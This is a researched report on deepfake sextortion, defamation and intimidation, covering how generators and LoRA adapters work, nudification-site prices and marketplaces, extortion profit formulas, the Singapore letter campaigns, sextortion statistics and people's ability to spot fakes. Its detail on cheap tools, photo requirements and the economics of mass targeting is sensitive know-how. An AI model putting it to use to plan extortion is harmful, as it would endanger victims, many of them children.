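# Deepfakes in Blackmail and Defamation: How Realism Drives the Harm and What It Means for Tool Design

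## What deepfakes are and how they became cheap

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with artificial intelligence so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. The name comes from r/deepfakes, a Reddit forum where users in late 2017 were posting pornography with famous women's faces swapped onto the performers. The word now also covers cloned voices and invented speeches, but sexual images still make up most of what circulates. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate of 98% in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*.

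A synthetic intimate image is a deepfake that shows a real person nude or in a sexual act without their consent. Researchers have not agreed on a term for these images. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the term "AI-generated non-consensual intimate images" and includes under it making such an image, distributing it, and threatening to do either for money. The paper adds that activists object to the common phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" suggests that the person depicted agreed to it.

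### Extortion, defamation and intimidation

People use these images against someone in three main ways, which differ in who has to see the image and what that viewer has to believe.

An extortionist threatens to release an image unless the victim pays or meets another demand. When the image is intimate, whether genuine or fabricated, this is usually called sextortion. The threat can work even if nobody but the victim ever sees the image, because it depends on what the victim expects other people to think.

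Defamation requires showing the fake to people who may take it as a record of something that happened, such as the victim's employer or spouse, and the damage depends on how many of them believe it. An image's persuasiveness is the likelihood that the relevant audience will believe it. This varies with the viewer, so a crude fake may convince a stranger but not the victim's sister. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes a student who opened a social media account in a teacher's name and posted invented messages alongside deepfake sexual images that the student had made from the teacher's wedding photographs.

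Intimidation aims to humiliate someone or frighten them into silence by releasing an image or threatening to. This can work even if nobody believes the image is real. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* quotes Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher and herself a target, who has written that the deeper purpose of such images is to "humiliate, shame, and objectify women", above all women who speak out. In a request Han's team collected, a buyer gave two reasons for wanting a deepfake of a particular woman, one of which was that it might humble her.

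Real cases often mix these aims. The South Korean student both defamed and humiliated the teacher. Many deepfakes are also made for none of the three aims. In nearly a quarter of the paid requests that Han and colleagues analysed, buyers openly mentioned their own sexual pleasure, and most targets were strangers to the people who ordered the videos. The prices that researchers have measured are therefore those of a general market in sexual fakes, where a blackmailer can buy on the same terms as anyone else.

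### How a generator puts a known face in a new scene

Face-swap programs like those of 2017 alter an existing video. The user collects many pictures of two faces, the target's and the performer's, and trains a neural network on both. One part of the network compresses either face into a short numerical code for its pose, expression and lighting. Two other parts learn to rebuild faces from these codes, one for each person. The program then encodes the performer's face in every frame and rebuilds it with the part trained on the target. The body, room and movement come from the original footage, and the new face looks convincing only at angles that the training pictures covered.

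Most image generators since 2022 work by diffusion, which Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) outline in *Deepfakes on Demand*. In training, the developer adds noise to a vast number of pictures, and the model learns to remove it, guided by a text description. To make a new picture, the trained model starts from pure noise and a new description, then removes noise step by step until a picture that fits the description remains. The model can draw generic bodies, rooms and daylight, but it has no data on what a private person looks like, so the user has to supply the likeness.

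One way to make a deepfake is to start with a real photograph and have a model redraw only part of it, a technique called inpainting. In a synthetic nude made this way, the face and background are real, but the model generates the body. Because so much of the picture is real, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, could not rely on a commercial AI-image detector to find such images and trained a separate classifier for them.

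Another way is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, in this case photographs of one person. Changing every parameter in a large model takes a lot of memory. The common shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each large table of parameters W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so that the model runs on W + BA. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers, while a 1,000 by 8 B and an 8 by 1,000 A hold only 16,000 in total, and only those need training. A small file called an adapter stores them, and anyone who loads it into the same base model can generate images of that person in whatever scene they describe.

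Image-to-video models, the most recent of these tools, need no training on the person. The user supplies one photograph and a line of text, and the model generates a short clip of that person moving.

### Who runs the model

Control over how a generator is used depends largely on whose computer runs it. A hosted service runs the generator on the provider's machines, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The provider can refuse requests, log them or filter the results. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters for anyone to download, run and modify, and cannot then supervise how people use the model. People also make adapters for open-weight models and share them on public platforms, chiefly Civitai and Hugging Face.

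A nudification tool is an app, website or chat bot made to turn a photo of a clothed person into a synthetic nude. Most of these are also hosted services, but their operators sell what other providers try to refuse, and they commonly run it on open-weight models that someone else developed. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the supply chain from a few developers, through a few distribution platforms, to the many people who modify models and the apps that give those models a simple interface. A newcomer to the business may not need a model. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) found that five of the 20 nudification websites it studied let other sites resell their generator, charging $92 on average.

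Nudification tools are hard to distinguish from ordinary photo editors because each operation involved has innocent uses. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a test of 155 face-swap services, which people mostly use for jokes and film clips. In that test, 70% of the services complied with a request to put a face on a nude image. General chatbots have the same problem. In December 2025, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls.

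### From scissors to a single photograph

Fake photographs of real people are much older than deepfakes. Darkroom workers were combining negatives in the nineteenth century, and people who wanted a sexual fake cut faces out of magazines and taped them onto other bodies. As Gibson and colleagues point out, the magazine method worked only on people whose pictures had appeared in print, and the joins showed. Photoshop could hide the joins, but it took skill and hours of work, which kept most people from making fakes this way.

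The face-swap software of 2017 was free, but it left users with much of the work. After Reddit banned r/deepfakes in February 2018, MrDeepFakes became the main site for the deepfake community. Guides there advised users to collect 3,000 to 15,000 images of the target's face, sort and align them, and then train for long stretches on a powerful graphics card. Half of the discussion threads that Han and colleagues counted in the forum's video-making sections were requests for help with a problem. In an earlier experiment that the same researchers describe, beginners could make a deepfake without much trouble, but not a realistic one.

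The effort needed to make a deepfake fell unevenly. In 2019, an app called DeepNude could already turn a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude in a few clicks, and Ding and colleagues put its active users at more than 95,000. It worked only on women because its developer had trained it on pictures of women. The developer withdrew it that June after a public outcry.

Then most of the remaining barriers fell within about five months of 2022. Kamachee and colleagues date the change from April, when OpenAI released DALL-E 2, the first system to produce near-photographic pictures reliably from a sentence. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers behind filters, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of it to make intimate images of particular people. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a comparably powerful model with open weights and a filter that any user could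 switch off. Its training data came from the open web and included sexual images. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method released in September, could train such a model to reproduce a new face from three to five photographs. Over the following months, volunteers trained versions of Stable Diffusion further on explicit pictures and built interfaces that hid the technical parts.

Indicator reports that by 2023, anyone with an internet connection and one photo of the target could make a deepfake. *My body is not your Porn* describes a Telegram bot that returned a sexual deepfake within five to seven seconds of receiving a woman's photo, in a chat room with more than 220,000 participants.

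Video followed the same course about three years later. Open-weight models that animate a still photograph spread in 2025, and their output has improved so much that Kamachee's group judged a small fraction of the explicit deepfake clips they came across "entirely indistinguishable" from genuine footage. The group acknowledges that this is a subjective impression, and it applies to the best clips, not the typical one. Over 41 days from late January to early March 2026, Cui, Wu and Zhang collected files from a section of the anonymous forum 4chan where users request and exchange sexual fakes. Of the 24,105 synthetic intimate images and clips they identified, 34% were videos, most of them between five and eight seconds long. Video still costs more to make than images. Through a paid programming interface, a clip from one popular model family costs about 17 times as much as an image, and running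 a video model at home requires a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with eight for still images.

Making a deepfake at home with open-weight models still takes some know-how, which people teach each other online. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments from another part of 4chan and found a recognisable group of "educators" who write guides, collect links and answer beginners' questions. They linked these educators to 56% of the cases in which a newcomer went on to make images. On Reddit, over the same months, they found less teaching and more advertising for nudification sites, which customers can use without this know-how.

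### What people pay

The earliest careful price figures come from MrDeepFakes, which closed in May 2025. Han and colleagues copied its public pages in October and November 2023, when it held about 43,000 videos of some 3,800 people. On its forum, buyers described the person they wanted in a video and sellers offered to make it. Most negotiations were private, but 58 posts named a price that a buyer would pay or a seller would accept. These prices averaged $87.50 a video and ranged from $1 to $1,500. A moderator who sold videos himself warned buyers that anything priced between $10 and $50 was certain to be poor work. Fifty-eight posts are too few for a reliable average, and a seller has an interest in criticizing cheaper rivals. But buyers were plainly paying for realism, since quality was the factor they mentioned most when choosing whom to hire.

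In July 2024, Gibson's team examined the automated alternative by going through 20 nudification websites, from the landing page to the attempt to delete an account. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photographs, so their findings cover what the sites advertised, not the images they produced. Nineteen of the sites were explicitly for making images of women. Eighteen offered automated undressing, and nine also offered to show the person in a sexual act. At the cheapest paid tier, an image cost $0.31 on average, with prices ranging from $0.06 to $1.00. Several sites gave away a first image but blurred or watermarked it. Seven sold watermark removal with their top subscription and seven charged for higher quality, so images that might pass as genuine cost more.

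Comparing $0.31 with $87.50 overstates the fall in price, because $87.50 bought a custom video and $0.31 buys a still image. Gibson's sample contains a better comparison. One of the 20 sites had human "experts" do the undressing with AI tools and charged $20 an image, about 65 times the automated average for much the same product. This is a single site, but it gives some idea of how much removing the human lowers the price.

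Prices do not seem to have changed much since. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies online harms, gives a usual range of $0.10 to $0.50 per image, with one to five free tries and subscriptions from $9.99 a month. The two samples differ, but the price of a still image had probably reached its floor by 2024. Supply and use kept growing. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 websites with a combined total of more than 40 million unique visitors a month, while the research company Graphika had counted 24 million for 34 providers in 2023. Some of the growth comes from counting more sites, and the 181 include face-swap and general editing sites, some of whose visitors presumably came for something else.

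Making an adapter requires no fee, but it takes as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt searched Civitai for models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439 by the end of 2024, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open-weight image model, and reached nearly 2,400 a month by December. The researchers also labelled about 2,000 deepfake models by hand and found that 96% depicted women.

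Those last figures come from tutorials and the makers' own descriptions, which may flatter the method. Hawkins and colleagues call the hardware consumer-grade, while Cui and colleagues describe the same 24 gigabytes as out of reach for many users, so whether it is cheap is debatable. The purpose of the models is even less certain. The Hawkins study relied on labels and produced no images. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "nude", though 14.5% carried "sexy". Civitai's rules forbade sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders who intended that use had good reason not to disclose it. The count shows how many ready-made likenesses were available, but not how many were used to make intimate images.

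People still commission deepfakes even though automated tools exist, and some of this trade has moved to ordinary marketplaces. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identifies 593 listings for explicit AI services on Fiverr, a general site for freelance work. About 83% of them advertised features that would allow deepfakes, and three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. Some sellers will train a custom adapter for explicit content. On Civitai, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counts 323 paid requests for deepfakes of real people. Of these, 289 were for deepfakes of women, and only 24 were for explicit content. People with neither money nor skill can get deepfakes on 4chan, where users post a photograph and describe what they want, and volunteers known as "wizards" make it for free.

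### From film stars to classmates

Mainly people who appear on screen for a living have thousands of clear pictures of their face from every angle. More than half of the people most often depicted on MrDeepFakes were actors, and Han's team suspects that the supply of footage is part of the reason. Almost anyone with a social media account has twenty photographs of themselves. Hawkins's group found a ready-made deepfake model of one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Practically everyone has at least one photograph of themselves.

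Private people were targets even in the face-swap period. MrDeepFakes claimed to allow only celebrities, with a minimum of 100,000 followers on most platforms. Yet 271 of the 1,942 people the researchers looked up (14%) fell far below that threshold, and the researchers could find no online presence for 29 of them. Two of the paid requests they read concerned someone the buyer knew personally. One buyer asked for a video of their partner and later thanked the seller for delivering it within a week from "just a few photos".

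Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the synthetic intimate images and clips on 4chan in early 2026 showed non-celebrities, which they compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Change over time can't explain the whole difference. MrDeepFakes nominally banned private targets and 4chan has no such rule, so a study of 4chan would have found more of them in any year. The software that sorted the pictures into celebrities and others was also wrong about 12% of the time in a check on 100 images.

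Better evidence that the range of targets widened as deepfakes became easier to make comes from differences within the same forum. Of the explicit adapters for particular people that users shared there, which need many photographs to make, 98.6% depicted famous women. Where one photograph is enough, most targets were not celebrities, and non-celebrities made up 60.3% of the videos, compared with 53.5% of the still images. Requests for private people also outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one. Some of the difference between formats may reflect what people want from each one rather than what it requires, but the pattern is what one would expect if a shortage of photographs had been limiting abusers.

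According to a tally that Medeiros and colleagues cite, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported students using nudification tools on classmates since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. In South Korea, students have also used them on their teachers.

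## How extortion with a fabricated image works

Most sextortion still relies on real images. The offender poses online as a possible partner, often of the victim's age, and steers the conversation until the victim sends a nude picture or undresses on a video call. In *Sexually Coerced Extortion*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, describes offenders who secretly record such encounters and demand money soon afterwards.

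An offender who wants a real image must first get the target to send one. The target may ignore the first message, see through the false profile, or chat for a week and never send a picture. An offender who fabricates the image doesn't need the target's cooperation. *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens* (Desai, 2026) reports a warning from Cybertip.ca, Canada's national tipline for child sexual exploitation, that offenders are "increasingly bypassing this step" and faking the picture themselves, often using only a profile photo.

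### From a public photo to a second demand

INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) describes any person with "accessible online visual content" as a potential victim. Canadian teenagers told the tipline that offenders had used photos the teenagers had posted on Instagram, Telegram, X and Discord. Sextortion can also follow a failed attempt at another fraud. People whom traffickers forced to work in scam centres have told investigators that their scripts usually begin with a false investment, and that they are instructed to turn to sextortion if the target won't invest.

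Making the image now takes seconds and costs cents, but the extorter also has to show that they can reach people the victim knows. The Straits Times' *Scammers using deep fake nude images to demand money from victims* (2024) describes the case of John (not his real name), a 21-year-old who met a woman on a dating app and had one video call with her. Hours later she sent him a picture of his face on a naked man's body and threatened to send it to his friends unless he transferred $1,000. He had never sent her a picture. John knew the threat was real because a friend told him he had received the nude. When the victim is a child, extorters often write the threat across the image itself. The Internet Watch Foundation has seen images on which extorters accused the child of serious crimes and included the child's personal information.

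Then the extortionist presses for a quick answer, because delay helps the victim. The victim might tell a parent, learn how common the crime is, or notice that a deadline has passed and nothing has happened. If the image is fabricated, they might also realise that they can truthfully tell everyone it is fake.

Extorters often ask children for gift cards. Across all internet crimes that people aged 17 or under reported to American authorities in 2025, prepaid and gift cards were the most common payment method, at 31% of transactions, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). In the cases that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *AI deepfakes* describes, extorters overwhelmingly wanted money from boys but more often wanted further sexual images from girls. A girl who gives in to a threat based on a fake then gives the extorter a real image, which can be used in the next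 threat.

Paying tends to bring another demand, because it shows that the threat works and that the victim can find money. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC, 2026), which collects reports of child exploitation in the United States, tells families that paying "rarely stops blackmail". If an extorter promises to delete a real image, the victim can't check that they did. With a fabricated image, even a kept promise gives little protection, because the extorter can make another from the same photo.

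An extorter who fabricates an image doesn't have to fake a romance, wait for a picture or risk the victim never sending one. The extorter still has to find the victim's contacts, frighten the victim and collect the money, and may have to argue with the victim, who knows the image is false.

### The letters and emails to Singapore officials

Singapore had two waves of this kind of extortion in 2024, both aimed at people with public careers. In March and April, more than 170 people reported receiving letters containing an obscene picture of a couple, with the recipient's face pasted onto it. Bernama's *Singapore Fm, Several Mps Receive Letters With Fake Distasteful Images, Threats* lists the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, among the recipients.

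The letters went to people's workplaces. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police advisory on extortionary mails* (2024), the senders appear to have found the photographs and work addresses on public websites. Each letter contained only a warning and an email address. If the recipient wrote back, the sender asked for money and threatened to post compromising photographs and videos on social media. This saved the senders work, because they pursued only people worried enough to reply.

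The Singapore Police Force's *12 Persons Investigated Following Police Investigations Into Extortionary Mails Involving Manipulated Photographs* (2024) describes a 50-year-old victim who wrote to the extortionists and then transferred S$20,000 to a bank account. The police investigated twelve people, aged 18 to 46, on suspicion of supplying bank accounts, SIM cards and access to government login accounts to syndicates abroad in return for commissions. Pasting in a face took the syndicates little effort, but getting the money out of Singapore apparently required a network of local helpers, whom the police could reach.

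The second wave came by email that November. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Extortionary Emails with Deepfake Images Sent to the Public Service* (2024) reports more than 100 recipients in over 30 government agencies within about two days. Five Cabinet ministers were among them, according to *In Singapore, political office-holders, gov’t agencies among over 100 victims of blackmail* (Chiu and Lim, 2024). This time the senders immediately demanded 50,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency that tracks the US dollar, or about $50,000. Each email contained what the sender called a screenshot from a compromising video. Members of Hong Kong's legislature had received similar emails a few days earlier.

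Every email had the same text and the same picture, apart from the face, which seemed to come from sources such as LinkedIn. This kept the work per target very low, but it also exposed the fraud. A lone recipient might worry that colleagues would believe the screenshot, but a hundred officials could compare their emails and see that they all appeared in the same scene. The government also told the public about the fraud. Nobody had reported losing money when the ministry published its statement on 28 November, though the emails were only two days old by then.

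The extortionists may not have needed AI for either wave. The ministry called the November images deepfakes, but the police described the pictures in the letters only as manipulated photographs, which someone could have made with Photoshop.

### When paying looks worthwhile to the victim

A formula shows how much of the pressure on a victim comes from realism. Let q0 be the chance that the extorter releases the image if the victim refuses to pay, and q1 the chance if the victim pays. Let b be the chance that the audience believes the image. Let D be the damage to the victim, in money, if the audience believes the image, and d the damage if the audience knows it is fake.

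If the extorter releases the image, the victim can expect damage of bD + (1 − b)d. Refusing therefore costs q0 times that amount on average. Paying costs q1 times that amount plus the demand, A. So paying looks worthwhile only when

A < (q0 − q1)[bD + (1 − b)d].

Suppose, for illustration, that paying lowers the chance of release from 0.5 to 0.3, and that a released image does $10,000 of damage if people believe it (D) and $2,000 if they don't (d). If the fake is convincing and the chance that people believe it (b) is 0.8, the expected damage from release is $8,400, and the most the victim should be willing to pay is 0.2 × $8,400, or $1,680. If the fake is crude and b is 0.1, the expected damage is $2,800 and the limit is $560, so the extorter can demand three times as much with the convincing fake.

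On the same assumptions, a genuine image that everyone believes would have a limit of $2,000, so the convincing fake is worth 84% as much to a blackmailer. A fake that nobody believes still has a limit of $400, because of d, the harm a fake does even when people know it is fake. If d were $8,000, the limits would be $1,920 for the convincing fake and $1,640 for the crude one, and realism would hardly matter. How much an extorter gains from a better generator therefore depends on both how often people believe a fake and how much harm a known fake does.

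The victim's decision depends on what they believe at the time. An extorter who sends the picture to one friend raises the victim's estimate of q0. Threatening to send it to an employer instead of a stranger raises D. A promise to delete everything lowers the victim's estimate of q1, whatever the extorter intends, and a short deadline leaves no time to correct any of these estimates.

The formula also shows why it matters so much whether paying works. If the extorter is just as likely to release the image after payment, the right-hand side is zero and no demand is worth meeting, however realistic the image. If paying lowers the chance only from 0.5 to 0.45, the limit for the convincing fake drops from $1,680 to $420. A must also include later demands, so a victim who expects one more demand of the same size should halve the amount they would pay now.

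Nobody seems to have measured q0 or q1 well. NCMEC says that paying rarely helps but gives no figure. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information told people to ignore the emails, saying that making contact or sending money emboldens the extorter to ask for more. Both organisations mostly hear about cases that went badly, because people who paid once or refused, and then never heard from the extorter again, have little reason to report it. Still, the extorter's incentives support the advice. Releasing the image earns the extorter nothing and gives up the threat, while a victim who has paid once is the best prospect for another payment.

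Victims can also lower q0 without paying. In Britain, under-18s can submit an image to Report Remove, a confidential service run by the Internet Watch Foundation and the helpline Childline (*Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’*, 2026).

The charity's analysts add a digital fingerprint of the image to lists that help websites block copies, sometimes before the extorter has posted anything. NCMEC offers a similar service called Take It Down. Blocking probably works less well against fabricated images, because it covers only the picture the child submitted and the extorter can generate another.

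### What the extorter earns

The extorter's average profit per target is rA − c, where r is the share of targets who pay, A is the demand and c is the cost of approaching one target. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of targets pay a demand of $300, which brings in an average of $3 per target. If each fake costs $50 to make, the extorter loses an average of $47 per target. If it costs 10 cents, the extorter makes an average of $2.90.

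If each image cost $50, one target in six would have to pay for the scheme to break even, so it would make sense only against a few carefully chosen people. At 10 cents an image, one in 3,000 is enough. An extorter can then send the threat to everyone whose photo and address they can find, and most recipients will be people no blackmailer would have bothered with before.

A cheaper image lowers c, while a more convincing one raises the most that each victim would pay, so the extorter can either ask for more or expect more people to pay the same amount. Once an image costs 10 cents, making it cheaper adds almost nothing to the profit, but making it more believable can add a lot.

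The image is only part of c, because somebody also has to find contacts, answer replies and pay commissions for bank accounts. If these cost more than $3 per target in the example, the extorter loses money even with a free image. The Singapore letters give a rough idea of real returns. One known payment of S$20,000 among 170 reports comes to about S$118 per report, far more than the cost of a stamp and a printed picture. The return per letter may have been lower, since many recipients probably threw theirs away without telling the police, or higher, if others paid and didn't report it.

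The FBI reports sextortion losses by age but mostly doesn't specify what kind of image the extorter used. In 2025, people under 20 lost an average of about $115 per complaint, and people over 60 lost about $2,430. People who complain are much more likely to have lost money than people who ignore a threat. But even if, for each person under 20 who complained, there were 99 unreported targets who paid nothing, the average loss would still be more than a dollar per target, over ten times the price of the 10-cent fake.

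The November emails seem unlikely to persuade any given recipient to pay, but sending them can still make sense. With the same 0.2 difference between q0 and q1, an official should pay $50,000 only if release would do more than $250,000 of damage. At 10 cents an image, however, one payment in 500,000 emails would cover the cost of the pictures, so a hundred refusals would give the sender no reason to stop.

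Extorters may still keep using real images. Getting them takes more labour, but presumably more of the victims pay. If winning a target's trust takes $5 worth of a worker's time, a fake costs 10 cents, and the demand is $300, the older method earns as much per target if its payment rate is only about 1.6 percentage points higher. In scam centres, where captive workers cost their bosses little, the required difference could be even smaller. INTERPOL expects schemes that combine sextortion with other frauds to keep growing. It also repeats an estimate that AI makes fraud 4.5 times as profitable, but that figure comes from research on cryptocurrency scams and may not apply to blackmail.

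### The death of Elijah Heacock

In February 2025, someone sent Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old from Glasgow, Kentucky, a nude image of himself and demanded $3,000 to keep it from his friends and family. CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes* describes the image as AI-generated. Heacock died by suicide on 28 February. His parents learned of the threat only when they found the messages on his phone.

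The press accounts agree on the threat to Elijah Heacock, and his family believes that it led to his death, but there is less support for the claim that AI made the image. WKYU's *There's never enough money that can be sent for this to stop* (2025) reports that investigators were looking into the events before his death as financial sextortion. The Manchester Enterprise's *Officials investigating possible sextortion case after teen’s death* adds that the county sheriff's office confirmed it was investigating the death but would not discuss the details, and that the FBI's Louisville office would neither confirm nor deny that it had a case. The AI Incident Database's *Elijah Heacock*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, calls the images "purported" AI output.

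If the image was fabricated, the case shows how little the formulas above capture, because they describe a person who weighs paying against being exposed. A frightened teenager may see exposure as unbearable and $3,000 as impossible, and may not know that anyone could help. The worst harm can then come before the extorter releases anything, and so before any audience can judge whether the image is real.

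### How many cases involve fabricated images

The largest counts, from the FBI and NCMEC, cover sextortion of every kind, and neither organisation says how many of the images were fabricated. The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion complaints in 2025, and people in their twenties were the largest age group. NCMEC received over 50,000 reports of children and teenagers facing sextortion for money that year, up from about 36,000 in 2024. The two totals overlap because the FBI passed more than 5,700 complaints involving minors on to NCMEC.

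The FBI received 89,129 extortion complaints of all kinds in 2025. Of these, 1,764, or about 2%, mentioned AI, with reported losses of $2.9 million. This is the nearest thing to an American figure for fakes, but it is a poor measure of fabricated nudes. The FBI applies the label to any complaint that refers to AI, so the count would leave out a victim who wrote only that the picture was fake, and it may include other crimes, such as false kidnappings with doctored photographs. Even if the FBI labeled only one AI case in ten, about four in five extortion complaints would have nothing to do with AI.

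British figures allow a slightly better estimate. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 1,175 of the reports that children made through Report Remove in 2025, and 394 of these involved sextortion. The charity's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 221 confirmed reports from that year in which the child said that at least some of the imagery was fake. The charity doesn't say how many reports fall into both groups. But even if all 221 were sextortion cases, 173 of the 394 would have involved no suspected fakes. The real number is probably much higher, since children also report fakes that nobody has used to blackmail them.

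In Britain, confirmed reports with suspected fakes reached 268 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Children have been able to mark an image as fake only since 2025, so some of the increase may come from more of them using the option. Sextortion reports had also passed the 2025 total by October 2026, and 95% involved boys, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. Because both counts are growing, it is hard to tell whether fakes make up a larger share of the extortion.

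Elsewhere the trend is clear, but there is no usable count of cases. INTERPOL has reports of AI-generated images in sextortion from every region of the world but no total. Canada's tipline describes the move to fabricated images as a growing trend and said in Desai's article that many of the young people who reported it had paid, but gave no numbers. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs the tipline, said in 2024 that it had processed close to 4,000 sexual deepfakes of children and teenagers in a year, but that is a count of images and videos, not extortion cases, and it includes ones that students made of their classmates.

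All of these figures leave out people who tell nobody. The FBI says that shame, fear and confusion often keep victims from reporting, and the head of the British charity called its record year "just the tip of the iceberg". Better awareness can also raise the counts, and the director of Childline thinks it explains part of the British increase. Most of NCMEC's reports come from technology companies, which see less as offenders move their conversations to encrypted apps.

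Some cases involving fabricated images may also be missed because of how sextortion is defined. Reporting on Elijah Heacock's death, the Louisville broadcaster WDRB gave the FBI's description of sextortion as an adult getting a child to produce and send a sexual image. A child who never sent anything might not recognise their own case in that description. But someone who knows the image is fake has nothing to confess and may find it easier to go to the police, or may just delete the message. Nobody has shown which of these is more common, so fakes could make up a larger or smaller share of reported cases than of all cases.

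## How belief in a deepfake damages a reputation

Realism drives the damage done by a defamatory fake only if two things are true of the people who see it. First, they must be bad at telling a good fake from a genuine recording, which affects b in the victim's formula, the chance that the audience believes the image. Second, believing the fake must make them think worse of the person shown than they would if they knew it was fake, which affects the gap between D and d.

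### Whether people can tell

In *Is this real?* (2026), Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues showed 2,203 students 200 faces each, half of them photographs and half generated. The students correctly identified 31% of the generated faces and 67% of the photographs. They would have done about as well by labelling two-thirds of the faces real at random.

Another 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips of people talking. They did better, catching 50% of the fakes and recognising 75% of the genuine clips, presumably because a moving face can show more errors. Software did not reliably do better than people. The better of two detection programs was 97% accurate on the still faces, but the better of two others was only 49% accurate on the videos, worse than the students.

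These fakes came from older generators and showed strangers. A defamer's audience often knows the target, which might make a fake easier to spot. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this for still pictures, and their paper's title states the result: *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*.

*What you see is not what you get anymore* summarises several tests of whether people can tell real still images from fake ones, with accuracy ranging from slightly below chance to about 75%. The best result came from a study of more than 50,000 people. Its images included full figures and group scenes, where an image generator can make more mistakes than in a cropped face. In another test, training raised accuracy only from 48% to 59%.

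Fake voices have probably improved the most. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), people listened to single clips in English or Mandarin and caught 73% of the synthetic ones. In the more recent *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners labelled cloned voices human 70% of the time and real voices 72% of the time, so they caught about 30% of the clones. The two experiments used different speakers and tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But the second also included synthetic voices that did not copy a particular person, and listeners labelled those human only 39% of the time.

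For defamation, a voice also has to sound like the right person. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* describes a test in which people heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener said yes in 83% of trials when one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, and in 11% of trials when the clips came from two different people with similar voices.

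### Quality, screens and expectation

Average detection rates don't show how much accuracy depends on the particular fake. Pehlivanoglu's team cites an experiment in which people detected "easy" deepfake videos with 71% accuracy and "very difficult" ones with 25%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

That experiment compared different videos, which may have differed in more than quality. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) started from a single educational video about viruses and made it worse in controlled ways. In their first experiment, with 333 Americans, a double image over the picture lowered the video's credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 355, neither a fainter double image nor a one-second delay in the sound made the video significantly less credible than the original.

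In the third experiment, with 365 people, the researchers replaced the presenter's face, voice or both with deepfakes that had visible or audible flaws. Only the version with both a fake face and a fake voice was significantly less credible than the original, at 5.64 compared with 6.18. Of the people who saw it, 54% thought someone had digitally altered the video, but on average they still found it credible.

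In this setting, poor quality lowered belief in a fake by about half a point. But viewers had little reason to look for flaws, since the presenter was unknown and the facts about viruses were true. Someone watching a colleague apparently confess to a crime has much more reason to look for them, so quality may matter more there. Wegmann's team also collected its data in 2023 and did not measure anyone's reputation.

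*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) cites research in which people were particularly bad at spotting difficult fakes on a phone. Screen size probably matters because the clues left in such fakes are small, such as a seam along the jaw or lips slightly out of sync with the words. The same research found that viewers are less likely to notice a fake when they agree with its content, which helps a defamer whose audience already dislikes the target.

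Most people also aren't looking for fakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), Lewis, Vu and colleagues showed 1,093 people in Britain five clips each of the actor Tom Cruise. Some participants' clips included one deepfake by a professional visual-effects artist. Among participants who received no content warning, 32.9% of those who saw the fake reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine clips.

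A third group learned beforehand that at least one clip was fake. Only 21.6% of them flagged the deepfake and nothing else, and nearly half flagged more than one video. Among those who flagged a single clip, roughly two in five chose correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The warning made people look harder, but it also led many of them to reject genuine footage.

Lewis and colleagues use Bayes' rule, which gives the right amount to change one's mind on new evidence, to explain why expectation matters so much. Let p be the chance, before watching, that a video is fake. Let f be the share of fakes that a viewer catches and g the share of genuine videos that the viewer recognises. When the viewer judges a video to be fake, the chance that it really is fake is

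fp / [fp + (1 − g)(1 − p)].

In Pehlivanoglu's video test, viewers identified 50% of the fake videos as fake and 75% of the real ones as real. If half of all videos are fake, a viewer this accurate who calls a video fake will be right 67% of the time. If only one video in a hundred is fake, the viewer will be right 2% of the time. So a person who rarely encounters deepfakes has good reason to ignore a slightly odd mouth. An employer who opens an attachment from a stranger is usually such a person, unless something about the message or its content makes a fake more likely.

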